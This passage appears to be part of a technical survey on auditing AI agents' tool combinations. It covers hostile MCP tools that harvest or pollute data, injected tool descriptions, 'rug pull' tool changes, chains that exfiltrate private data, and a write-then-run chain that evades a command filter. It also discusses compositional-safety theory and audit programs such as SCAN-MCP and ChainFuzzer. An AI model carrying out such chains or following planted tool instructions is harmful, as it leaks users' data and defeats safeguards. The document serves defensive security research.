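Some attacks that involve several tools are not gadget chains in this sense, because one of the tools is hostile. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues study what they call cross-tool harvesting and polluting. The attacker publishes a tool whose description presents it as a useful companion to a popular one, for instance by offering to prepare the popular tool's input. The agent then calls the hostile tool just before or after the popular one. The hostile tool can collect private information from the task (harvesting) or alter what the popular tool receives or returns (polluting).

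Li, Cui and colleagues built a program that generates such hostile tools and automatically tests them against real ones. They ran it on 66 tools from two widely used collections, LangChain and Llama-Index. The hostile tools inserted themselves alongside at least 75% of the real ones. Harvesting then worked against 72% of that group and polluting against 68%. These percentages measure how many ordinary tools are vulnerable to such attacks. They don't measure how common hostile tools are.

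The Java equivalent of a hostile tool would be a library containing malicious code. An attacker who can get such a library installed doesn't need to assemble a chain from other people's methods. A user who discovers a hostile tool can also remove it without losing anything useful, whereas removing any of the tools in the GitHub case would take away something the user wants.

Hostile tools can also act earlier than a library could. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious tool description on an MCP server can influence the model before the agent has called any of that server's tools, because the model reads the descriptions first. An audit that treats only tool results as sources would miss this influence.

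Zhao and colleagues consider the hostile-server assumption too restrictive, because the attacker must first persuade the user to install or trust an unverified server. Li, Cui and colleagues reply to such objections that developers often import tools in bundles and that some platforms publish contributions without vetting them. This is a good reason to vet tools, but even careful vetting would not have prevented the GitHub leak, in which every tool was trustworthy.

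### No code connects the tools

It may be hard to tell which method a Java call will run, but the call appears in the code, whereas agent tools don't call one another. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects commands that contain certain dangerous words, but it doesn't check the contents of a file that a command runs, so the first tool can affect what the second one does. An ordinary call-graph analysis finds no edge between them, even with the full source code of both, because the connection exists only when a user or a model calls one after the other.

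The link can be a file, a database record, the state of a web browser or the conversation. It can also outlast the agent's session. Shah and Kathrotia describe attacks in which the agent alters a test file and nothing happens until an automated build runs that file. The FreePBX chain, in which a task scheduler acted on a stored record, had the same kind of delay.

Agent tools give an attacker more ways to connect two steps than Java does. Chains are also harder to find, because an auditor has to infer the links from what the tools do. Auditors usually represent these links as a tool graph, in which each node is a tool and an edge means that one tool's result or effect can feed or enable another.

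The tool graph is small, however. Apache Dubbo has nearly a million methods, while the 100 MCP servers that Zha and colleagues examined closely had 754 tools in total. In a later article, Invariant Labs (2025) argued that a security analysis must consider every combination of an agent's tools, because the agent might use any of them. Twenty tools have 1,048,576 combinations, without counting different orders. A tool graph reduces the first stage to 380 questions, one for each ordered pair of tools. A computer can search such a graph quickly, so most of the difficulty is in answering those questions correctly.

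### The model can adapt each step

A Java attacker has to fit each gadget to the next, using the library versions the victim has installed. An attacker who targets an agent can leave much of this work to the model. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which files the victim has or which servers are connected. The model has the list of tools in its context, so it can choose a tool that suits the planted request. It can also convert one tool's output into the format another requires, or edit a file between two calls.

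Chains are easier to design for agents than for Java, but less certain to work because the attacker has less control. A Java method always runs when called, whereas a model may ignore or refuse a planted instruction, and models differ greatly in how often they do. The choice of tools also matters. Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains made from popular tools, and one failed in all ten attempts. Its tools collected web pages, retrieved work plans and created folders in a music collection. They concluded that it is hard to get a model to use such unrelated tools together.

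The model's flexibility mostly makes auditing harder. Taint analysis follows a value through code whose behaviour is fixed. In an agent, the value passes between tool calls through a model that may summarise, translate or reformat it, and no line of code determines which parts of the context affect the result. A cautious auditor has to assume that anything in the context can influence every later call, which leads to many false alarms.

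Testing is also less conclusive for agents. A successful run proves that a chain is possible, in Java or in an agent. But even if ten attempts against an agent fail, the eleventh may succeed, or the same request may work in different words. Park points out that an attacker can try many phrasings and needs only one to work.

### Text fits almost anywhere

Java's types rule out many chains. A field that must hold a number can't hold a transformer, and a class that isn't serializable usually can't appear in the attacker's bytes. MCP tools also declare what arguments they accept, but a declaration often requires only text, which a model can always produce. Whether the model calls a tool depends largely on the tool's description, and Shen and colleagues note that the protocol doesn't validate that description.

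Zha and colleagues' results suggest that what tools do limits how they can be combined, even when their formats are compatible. Their program used a language model to judge, for ordered pairs of tools on the same server, whether the first tool's result or side effect could feed the second or make it possible to use. Of the 9,871 recorded answers, 7,785 (about 79%) were no. For example, a tool that converts currencies may return text, but that text is of little use to a tool that deletes calendar entries.

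The researchers checked the accepted links by hand and found that about 98% were correct. They did not measure how many real links the model rejected, because finding every link in so many servers was not feasible. The figures also leave out links between different servers, such as the one in the Git case.

Many routes remain even with four pairs in five excluded. Twenty tools can form 116,280 sequences of four different tools. If 21% of the possible links were real and evenly spread, about 1,100 of those sequences would be connected all the way through. Most would probably be harmless or impractical, but an auditor can't discard them by looking at types. The loose fit between tools makes chains easier to build but harder to find accurately, because the auditor must judge meaning instead of relying on a mechanical check.

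### Tools can change after approval

A Java application keeps the same libraries until somebody installs a new version, and developers can repeat an audit then. A tool on an MCP server may change with no installation to prompt a new audit. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, passes on a warning about the "rug pull", in which a tool that looked safe when the user approved it has a different definition a week later. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* describes a scenario in which the agent picks up the new version automatically. The change happens outside the user's own code, so routine review doesn't catch it.

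These warnings are about hostile operators, but an honest one could complete a chain by accident. For example, the maintainer of a note-taking server might add an option to email a note to a colleague, so that a tool that could only read private text can now send it out. Harmless-looking library updates have completed Java chains in the same way.

Such changes give attackers new chains and shorten the useful life of an audit. A user can save each tool's description and compare it with the current one, and CrowdStrike recommends detecting changes and pinning versions. But many servers run on computers the user doesn't control, and their operators can change the code without changing the description. Shen and colleagues note that MCP gives the application no way to verify that either the code or the description is still what the user approved.

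### One tool can play every role

Zhao and colleagues found two tools that could fill all three of their roles. One runs any command it is given, so it can fetch a web page, read a private file and send the contents to another computer. The closest gadget in Commons Collections is InvokerTransformer, which can call any method by name, but an attacker still needs other gadgets to reach it. An attacker doesn't need a combination of tools if the agent has a command tool.

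Anyone who reads the list of tools can see that a command tool is dangerous, but the details are harder to find. An audit that works backward from that tool will probably report that every source can reach it. Each report would be correct, but the auditor would learn little more from all of them than from the tool's name.

A tool graph also represents the command tool as a single node, whatever happens inside it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that software monitoring an agent's tool calls can access the text of a command, but the command may start a script whose actions are visible only to the operating system. Coding agents commonly need to run commands, for example to test a program. For these agents, a list of the files, passwords and network connections that their commands can reach is more informative than a map of the other tools.

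## Why is it not enough to check each tool separately?

In the GitHub leak, a reviewer could have correctly approved each of the server's tools, because the leak needed several of them together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves mathematically that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together, using only three items and one rule.

Spera's model describes what a system can do as a set of capabilities. Some come directly from a tool, such as reading a private file, and others result from using several capabilities together. A rule lists some capabilities as preconditions and others as effects. It fires, adding its effects to what the system can do, only when all its preconditions are present. The capabilities and rules together form a capability hypergraph, a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two nodes at once.

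The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can eventually reach from that set. An algorithm can compute it by applying every rule whose preconditions are in the set, adding the effects, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris. The agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. The first round adds searches for flights, hotels and visa requirements, and the second adds a way to find the best price. After five rounds the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example, the last being a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

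An auditor then lists the forbidden capabilities. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

### The smallest example

Suppose the only rule is that "read private data" and "send messages out" together produce "disclose private data", which is forbidden. We then have three closures to compute.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Read private data | Yes |
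| Send messages out | Send messages out | Yes |
| Read private data, send messages out | Read private data, send messages out, disclose private data | No |

The rule lacks a precondition in the first two rows, so it fires only in the third. This example alone proves Spera's theorem that safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that combining two safe sets doesn't always give a safe one.

Even a better test of individual tools would miss some harmful combinations. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this for agents that exchange messages. In the proof, one agent sends a number and another runs a dangerous program only if it receives the right number. Each agent is harmless alone, and a pair is harmful only if the numbers match.

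Their argument also applies to tools. In the example above, an agent with two reading tools is safe, and so is one with two sending tools. A test of individual tools that never rejects a safe pair must therefore approve both kinds, so it will also approve the unsafe pair of one reading tool and one sending tool. A stricter test could reject every tool that reads private data, but it would also reject safe agents that can only read.

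### Why an ordinary graph misses the problem

In what Spera calls a capability graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first alone is enough to provide the second. When two sets of capabilities are combined, anything the combined set can reach lies on a chain of arrows from a single capability, so one of the original sets could already reach it. In symbols, cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), where the closure cl(*X*) is everything that set *X* can reach. Two safe sets therefore always combine into a safe set in the graph, even if combining them is dangerous in the real system.

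These arrows can't represent the example correctly. An arrow from "read private data" to "disclose private data" makes the reading tool look dangerous on its own, and without any arrow the pair looks safe. Spera acknowledges that one can add an artificial node for "can both read and send". But a search must then count that node as reached only when both capabilities are present, which is the joint rule in another form.

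The tool graphs described earlier are less limited, because an edge from a file reader to a mail sender exists only if the user has installed both. A search over pairs of tools or paths between them can find this leak. Such a search is less suited to finding harm that depends on two paths at once, such as the GitHub leak.

Checking every pair isn't enough either, since a rule can have three preconditions. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) looks for harmful combinations of updates in agents that change their own memory, instructions and tools as they work. None of the updates came from an attacker. In one example, an update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and an update to its memory adds a bank account that the group may use. Bob gains access to the account only if the agent has both updates.

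For groups of three updates, they tested all eight combinations. They considered only groups in which every smaller combination stayed safe and useful. The full combination was unsafe in 15 of 138 such groups on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tests, and in 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, another set of agent tests. An auditor who had tested every pair would have approved all 18. A model may behave differently on another run, so some of those pairs may be less safe than they seemed.

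Larger joint rules also give an auditor more harmful combinations to miss. According to *Safety as Computation* (2026), a rule with *k* preconditions that leads to something forbidden creates at least 2^(*k*−1) − 1 pairs of sets that are safe separately but unsafe together. That means at least one pair for two preconditions, three pairs for three, and 511 for ten.

### What is quick to compute and what is slow

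A computer can find a closure quickly. It counts the missing preconditions for each rule, lowers the count each time one is met, and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, this takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*.

If one run shows that an agent's complete set of tools is safe, every smaller set is safe too, provided the rules are right, because adding capabilities can only enlarge a closure.

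If the complete set of tools is unsafe, the auditor will want to know which tools are responsible. Spera calls a set minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one tool makes it safe. In the example, the only such set is the pair of reading and sending. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. If so, no fast method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems most computer scientists consider hard is easy.

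This claim conflicts with Spera's own definitions. One can decide the question by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. For a set of twenty capabilities, that takes 21 runs of the fast method.

Finding the smallest unsafe set is hard, though, as Spera's construction shows. It arranges capabilities in groups, and the forbidden capability appears only if the starting set includes at least one member of every group. Finding the smallest such starting set is the hitting set problem. *The Complexity of Dependency Detection and Discovery in Relational Databases* (2021) notes that this was one of the first 21 problems Karp proved NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would mean P = NP.

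Listing all the minimally unsafe sets can also take very long because there may be so many. If harm requires one tool from each of thirty pairs, there are more than a billion. Auditors may seldom need the full list. To find one minimally unsafe set, they can start with an unsafe set and remove tools one at a time, putting a tool back only if the set is safe without it. This takes at most one audit run per tool.

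### How common are joint preconditions?

The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Spera's evidence on frequency comes from 900 trajectories (records of the steps in a task) from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. An automatic rule counted a trajectory if some capability in it required several others together and no chain of single-precondition rules could have produced it. The rule counted 383 trajectories (42.6%), including 47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench.

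Spera could compare the TaskBench results with dependency labels that people had verified. ToolBench has no such labels, so two people labelled a tenth of its trajectories by hand. Their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure measures how well the two people agreed, not how often the automatic rule was right. Spera acknowledges that the rule may count too many or too few, and plans to repeat the study on two more benchmarks. A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), confusingly attributes the same percentage to sessions of a telecommunications system with twelve capabilities.

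Even if the figure is accurate, it counts ordinary joint preconditions, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. It shows that a model of tool use should include joint rules, but it does not estimate how many agents could leak data.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring harm in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They studied skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding agents. Their program assigned each skill some of eight capabilities and checked for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed on their own. These form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of the pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

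Most of those were false alarms. Two language models and then a person reviewed a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. Weighted by how common each combination was, 18.2% of the matches were real risks. Wang and colleagues made a further assumption about pairs that match several combinations, and estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. That is about 8,600 pairs that a check of single skills would have approved.

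### Capability rules in Datalog

Spera's second paper shows that the capability model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts in a database. The joint rule in the example becomes "if the system has *read private data* and *send messages out*, then it has *disclose private data*". The starting capabilities are the facts, and the closure is the program's least model, the smallest set of facts that includes the starting ones and satisfies every rule. Any program in this form of Datalog can also be translated into a capability hypergraph.

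An auditor can therefore use existing database methods, which can update the conclusions that depend on a new tool without starting again. Each conclusion has a derivation, a list of the facts and rules that led to it, which another person can check.

The equivalence also shows the model's limits. In this form of Datalog, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so adding a capability can never make an unsafe system safe in the model. A tool that asks the user for permission before each message may well reduce the danger, but to represent that, the auditor would have to change the rule for sending messages rather than add "ask permission" to the list of capabilities.

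### What if the system can create new things?

Closure is quick to compute partly because the list of capabilities is fixed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a similar question without that restriction. They described a computer's access rights as a table. Each row is a user or running program, each column is a resource, such as a file, and each cell holds the rights that the user or program has over that resource. Commands change the table if certain rights are already present. For instance, a file's owner can give someone else the right to read it.

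They called a table safe for a given right if no sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that didn't have it before. Then they proved that safety is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Rows of the table represent the machine's memory, commands imitate its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every machine. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither concerns this theorem.

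The imitation depends on commands that create new rows, because the machine may need ever more memory. Without such commands, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Joint conditions also make the question harder. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, safety in systems that never take a right away is undecidable if commands can have two conditions, but decidable if each has only one. Spera's model has joint conditions and never takes a capability away, but it can't create new ones, so its safety question stays easy.

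An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the 1976 case. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. The question becomes decidable if the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited, and the auditor has a workable test for dangerous programs, but it can still be PSPACE-complete.

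These results rule out a method that works for every system, but an auditor may still be able to settle a particular case. Harrison and colleagues said that their results should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to consider restricted or individual cases. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* adds that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. An agent with a fixed list of tools and known rules is also a restricted case, but it stops being one if a tool can run arbitrary commands, unless the auditor assumes that the tool can do anything.

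### What the capability model assumes

Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that joint rules behave this way, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work on Android phones, including a study that checked 13 million pairs of apps for risky communication. Spera's contribution is mainly to apply the idea to agents and to show how small an example can be. The age of the mathematics helps auditors because the methods are well tested.

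A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know the rules in advance. The closure in the example includes disclosure only because the rule for disclosure was already there. For Anthropic's Git server, an auditor would have needed a rule that writing files and using Git together let an attacker run commands. Without it, the closure would have looked safe. Spera suggests learning rules from records of what agents have done, but records of normal work are unlikely to include a combination that nobody has tried.

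The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability. In practice, a password can expire, a user can withdraw permission, or a session can end before the next step. This assumption mostly leads to false alarms, because the closure may combine capabilities that are never available at the same time. It can also hide dangers caused by removing something, such as when one tool switches off a safeguard, unless the auditor lists "safeguard off" as a capability.

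Finally, the list of forbidden capabilities is fixed, but harm often depends on context. The agent that looked up a colleague's flight and told the team had to read private mail and send a message. Those two capabilities are the forbidden pair in the smallest example. The agent's closure is the same whether the message goes to the team or to a stranger. To distinguish these cases, an auditor has to examine which data reaches which recipient and who can influence that choice.

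## How is such an audit of an agent's tools carried out?

Researchers audit an agent's tools mainly by reading either the source code behind the tools or the list of tools that a particular agent has. SCAN-MCP, the program that Zha and colleagues published in November 2026, analyzes the source code of one MCP server at a time. It finds the code that runs each tool, labels what that code takes in and what it does, works out which tools can feed or enable which others, and searches the resulting graph for harmful chains.

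The audit assumes that the server is honest and that the attacker can only call its tools, either directly or through ordinary prompts. It therefore treats anything a caller can put into a tool's arguments as untrusted. Such an attacker has an easier start than one who relies on indirect prompt injection.

### Finding the code behind each tool

An MCP server publishes a list of its tools. The code that runs when a model calls a tool, known as its handler, may be in another file under another name. An analysis program has to find the handlers first, because an outsider's data enters there. This is usually easy for ordinary websites, since common web frameworks require programmers to state which function handles requests to which address.

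MCP servers don't all expose their tools in the same way. For *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) manually examined 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects and sorted them by how they did it.

| How the project exposes its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declares each tool directly | 54 | 30 |
| Calls a separate registration function | 1 | 14 |
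| Sends every call through a shared dispatcher | 13 | 44 |
| Custom, mixed or unrecognised | 32 | 12 |

A shared dispatcher is harder to follow than a direct declaration. Hou and colleagues give the example of a server that downloads web pages. One function returns the list of tools, including "fetch_html". A second function receives the tool calls and, if the requested name is "fetch_html", passes the arguments to a function in a different file. If a server has many tools behind one dispatcher, an analysis that starts at the dispatcher will mix their inputs and report paths that no single call can take.

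Other servers look up the handler in a table, or build its name at runtime by adding "handle_" before the tool's name. The second method causes the same difficulty as reflection in Java, because the code contains no visible call to the handler.

Hou and colleagues' own program, MCP-BiFlow, handles this variety with a long list of known patterns. It recognises ten ways of announcing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call to a handler, and it joins the two by the tool's name. When the researchers switched off this step, which comes before any analysis of chains, the number of confirmed cases in their review set fell by about a third, from 424 to 287.

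SCAN-MCP relies less on fixed patterns. It scans the project for places that seem to register tools and takes each tool's name as a starting point. It then searches the same file, and the project's own files that this one imports, for possible handlers. A language model proposes the likeliest match, which the program accepts only after three checks against the source code:

- The proposed handler is in the registration file or in one of the project's own files that the registration file can reach.
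- The surrounding code connects the handler to the tool's name, description, argument format or dispatcher.
- The handler really is at the location the model gave.

The program records the model's confidence and reasoning but doesn't use either to decide whether to accept a match. If no proposal passes, SCAN-MCP marks the tool as unresolved and leaves it out of the rest of the audit, so it can't report any chain that passes through that tool. In the full study, 9,654 of the 90,200 tools were unresolved, or about one in ten.

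### Labelling what each tool takes in and does

SCAN-MCP starts at the handler and extracts a slice, the part of the server's code that can run when someone calls the tool. It follows calls to the project's own functions, but for calls to outside libraries it records only the function's name and arguments.

Most slices are shallow. When Zha and colleagues followed the calls for 668 tools as far as they led, 476 (71%) went no more than one call deep and none went deeper than five. Following the code is therefore a smaller part of the work than in Java, where a search may have to consider thousands of versions of one method.

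A language model then reads each slice, summarises the tool's purpose and lists its sources and sinks. It assigns each source or sink a type from a fixed list, which includes untrusted user input, file reading, file writing, network requests and command execution. Zha and colleagues don't rely on the developer's description, because descriptions are optional and often omit behaviour that matters for security.

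The prompt also tells the model to quote the code that supports each entry, but no program checks every quotation during the audit. The automatic checks are narrower and look for known operations, such as starting a process or opening a file. Zha and colleagues later compared 2,792 quotations with the code and found that 2,618 matched, either exactly or after the researchers standardized the formatting.

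Using these labels, SCAN-MCP first looks for dangerous flows within single tools, such as when a tool runs whatever command it receives, and then looks for chains of tools.

### Linking the tools and applying the gates

SCAN-MCP prompts the model with two yes-or-no questions about every pair of tools on a server, once in each direction. The first question is whether one tool's result or side effect could feed data to the other, perhaps through a file, a database record or a shared setting. Zha and colleagues call this relation dataflow. The second is whether one tool could meet a condition that the other needs, as when one tool opens the web page on which another clicks. They call this enablement.

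At this stage the model works only from the tools' names and summaries. It gets the code again later, when it examines a complete chain. If a summary doesn't mention that a tool saves its result to disk, the model may reject a real link, and the chain will never reach that examination.

Six fixed rules, or gates, then determine which paths through the graph count as candidate chains.

| Gate | Requirement |
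|---|---|
| 1 | For each link, the model answered yes to dataflow, enablement or both |
| 2 | The first tool has a source on a list of untrusted inputs |
| 3 | The last tool has a sink on a list of operations that affect the server or expose data to the network |
| 4 | The links connect the first tool to the last without using any tool twice |
| 5 | At least one link is a dataflow link |
| 6 | The path has at most three links, and so at most four tools |

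Ordinary code applies the gates, so the same labels and answers always produce the same candidates. But mistakes in those labels and answers lead to mistakes in the candidates. For example, if the model overlooks a tool's sink, the audit can't find chains that end with that tool.

Gate 5 also seems inconsistent with some of the published figures. Zha and colleagues classify one of the 20 chain reports they checked by hand, and 3% of all their chain reports, as involving enablement only. Gate 5 should have excluded those reports. Perhaps a later step classified them on a different basis, but the paper doesn't explain this.

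### A worked example with four tools

The file-writing and command-running tools from Zha and colleagues' example illustrate the gates. An attacker can use the first tool to put a forbidden operation in a file and the second to run that file, which gets past the second tool's list of forbidden words.

Suppose the same server also has two harmless tools. One is a clock that takes no input and returns the time, and the other displays a short notice on the user's screen. The four tools form 12 ordered pairs. If every pair were linked, there would be 12 paths with one link, 24 with two and 24 with three, or 60 in all.

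In the published example, the model answers that writing a file can feed into running a command. Suppose, for illustration, that it also accepts four other links, since a command's output and the time could each go into a file or a notice, and that it rejects the other seven pairs. Only eight of the 60 paths then consist entirely of accepted links.

| Paths | Result |
|---|---|
| Clock → write; clock → notice; clock → write → run; clock → write → run → notice | Fail Gate 2, because the clock takes in nothing from an attacker |
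| Run → notice; write → run → notice | Fail Gate 3, because showing a notice neither affects the server nor exposes data to the network |
| Write → run; run → write | Pass all six gates, if file writing is on the list for Gate 3 |

Gate 6 removes nothing here, since a path through four different tools can't have more than three links anyway.

One of the two remaining chains is the real attack. The other is of little use to an attacker because it saves the output of a command that the server already allowed. The gates pass both because they check only the types of source and sink and the connections between tools. They don't check the list of forbidden words that makes the file necessary, so the model and the analyst have to identify the list's role when they examine the chain itself.

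### Candidate, reported and confirmed

Zha and colleagues sort SCAN-MCP's output into three levels of assurance. A path that passes the gates is a candidate, meaning its sources, sinks and links appear correct in theory.

The model next drafts a demonstration for each candidate, specifying which tools to call, with what inputs, and what observable effect should follow, such as a new file or an outgoing connection. A candidate with an acceptable draft becomes a reported finding. In a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP rejected 68% of 470 drafts for single tools and chains combined, leaving 150 findings. Nobody has run the demonstrations at this point, so the expected effects are still the model's predictions.

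Analysts confirm a finding only after following the draft in an isolated virtual machine and observing the predicted effect. They call the tools directly, so confirmation shows that the chain works but not that an agent's model would carry it out. An unconfirmed report may still be correct, because some servers needed an account or a storage service that the analysts didn't have.

JDD confirms Java chains automatically by generating objects and running them. Zha and colleagues did this by hand because MCP servers often need individual set-up, and they leave automation to future work. They tried to confirm reports only for the 100 sampled servers, so their totals for all 10,121 servers include unconfirmed reports.

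### How much work is it?

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, and the number of paths grows much faster. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. The number of possible paths with at most three links is

*n*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3).

Zha and colleagues measured the time and cost on a server with 22 tools. With ten requests running in parallel, each pair took 0.44 seconds and cost $0.00041. The table applies those rates to other numbers of tools.

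| Tools | Ordered pairs | Possible paths of at most three links | Time for all pairs | Cost of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 5 seconds | $0.005 |
| 9 | 72 | 3,600 | 32 seconds | $0.03 |
| 22 | 462 | 185,262 | 3.4 minutes | $0.19 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 95,089,500 | 73 minutes | $4.06 |

Most servers in the study had fewer than ten tools, so asking about every pair costs a few cents at most. Examining a complete chain is more expensive, at $0.0015, and takes 1.23 seconds. Examining all 185,262 paths on the 22-tool server would take about 63 hours and cost about $280. However, the model rejects most links. If it accepted 21% of them, as in the 100-server sample, and the accepted links were evenly spread, about 2,100 paths would remain, and examining them would cost about $3. Gates 2, 3 and 5 would then reduce the number further.

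Matching a tool to its handler costs about $0.007 and takes about ten seconds. At these rates, asking about pairs costs more than matching once a server has more than about 18 tools. Zha and colleagues estimate that matching all 90,200 tools would take 10.5 days on one machine and cost $631.

These figures are low partly because each server was audited alone. Five servers with 20 tools each have 1,900 ordered pairs of tools within them. An agent connected to all five has 9,900, because any tool's output might also go to a tool on another server. SCAN-MCP doesn't examine links between servers, so it would miss the one between Anthropic's Git and file-system servers.

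An audit can ask fewer questions by discarding some pairs of tools beforehand. The program in *AgentRaft* (2026) compares the inputs and outputs that the tools declare, drops the pairs that can't pass data to each other, and has a language model check the rest. This should help most where tools declare specific types. But many agent tools accept any text, and if one tool stores a file that another reads, that link may not appear in either tool's declaration.

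### Working backward from dangerous calls

SCAN-MCP checks every pair of tools before identifying which tools are dangerous. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dangerous operations, so the first part of its program is the closest of these methods to a backward search for gadget chains. It analyzes complete agent applications and needs each tool's interface, description and source code.

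The program starts with a list of Python functions that run commands, execute code, send network requests, fill in templates or query databases. When it finds one of these functions in a tool's code, it traces the function's arguments backward. The tool counts as a sink tool only if its input can influence at least one of those arguments, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't qualify. In 20 open-source agent applications, 199 of 998 tools were sink tools.

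From each sink tool, the program works back to tools that could supply its input. It uses two rules:

- **Direct dependency:** one tool returns something that the next accepts, such as a web address, or a larger result that contains one.
- **Indirect dependency:** one tool stores something, in a file or a database for example, and the next can read or execute what is stored there.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The sink is a tool that runs a file. Tracing backward from it leads to a file-writing tool that can store the file, a download tool that can provide its contents, and a search tool that can provide the address to download from. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the user's machine.

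The two rules deliberately allow too many links, so a language model then judges whether an agent might plausibly follow each whole chain in a realistic task. For example, it should discard a chain from summarising a document to creating a database index, because although both tools handle text, the summary doesn't help create the index. After this filter, 2,388 candidate chains remained, an average of 12 per sink tool.

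The filter is a reasonable way to save effort, but it could remove some real attacks, because an attacker's instructions don't have to form a sensible task. Zhao and colleagues tested a chain of unrelated tools and it failed, which is some evidence for the filter. However, they tested only one such chain, and a different model might have carried it out.

ChainFuzzer and SCAN-MCP also use their language models at different points. SCAN-MCP's model judges pairs of tools, and fixed rules then assemble the chains. In ChainFuzzer, fixed rules propose the links and the model judges the assembled chains. SCAN-MCP can therefore lose every chain that uses a link if its model wrongly rejects that pair, whereas a wrong rejection by ChainFuzzer's model removes only one chain. But ChainFuzzer's rules must recognise a link from the code and declared fields before its model can judge any chain that uses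 it.

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) questions how much an auditor should conclude from the presence of a dangerous call. Cui compares three tools that contain the same command-running function. The first passes the agent's input straight to the function. The second replaces the input with a fixed value beforehand. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values before passing it to the function. ChainFuzzer's rule would exclude the second tool but treat the first and third alike.

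Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, also traces data backward from each sensitive operation, but it keeps all three tools and records details around each operation, including where the data may come from and any checks that may restrict it. A person must then judge whether those checks are sufficient. The program traces data locally in the code, so it is more useful for deciding whether a tool has a dangerous sink than for finding links between tools.

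An auditor who also has the agent's source code can see more of the context. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph that includes the agents, their prompts and memory, and any approval steps along with the tools. In the paper's example, a research agent that can search the web may hand its task to a second agent that can send email, and the email tool requires approval. The graph shows both the route from the web to the email tool and the approval step on it.

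Analyzing the code cannot establish whether the research agent will hand over the task, because that depends on its model's output at run time. The graph therefore contains every route the program permits, including some that may never occur. AgentFlow covers programs written with five common frameworks but excludes finished products such as Claude Code, whose users mostly change the set of tools by editing a configuration.

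### Auditing a deployed configuration

Toxic flow analysis is meant for users in that position. Invariant Labs announced it in July 2025, shortly after the security company Snyk bought the firm. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The second finds and scores the sequences that would breach security. The analysis can also use records of what the agent does in operation.

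Neither company explained in its announcement how the scores work or how the program decides that one tool can follow another. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which lists the warnings its scanner can give, is more specific about what counts as toxic.

| Toxic flow | Tools it requires |
|---|---|
| Data leak | One that reads untrusted content, one that reads private data and one that can send data to an attacker |
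| Destructive | One that reads untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money |

The GitHub leak fits the data-leak pattern, with the issue reader, the private-repository reader and the tool that opens pull requests filling the three roles. In Spera's terms, each pattern is a joint rule that fires when the agent has a tool for every role. One tool may fill several roles. Under Invariant Labs' definitions, the auditor doesn't have to show that data can pass from one particular tool to another, because the model's context can connect any of them.

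This makes the analysis simpler than SCAN-MCP's but less specific. With the tools in the worked example, the command tool would probably count as destructive whether or not the server could write files. A warning about that tool would be correct, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that an attacker can get around the list of forbidden words by writing a file and then running it.

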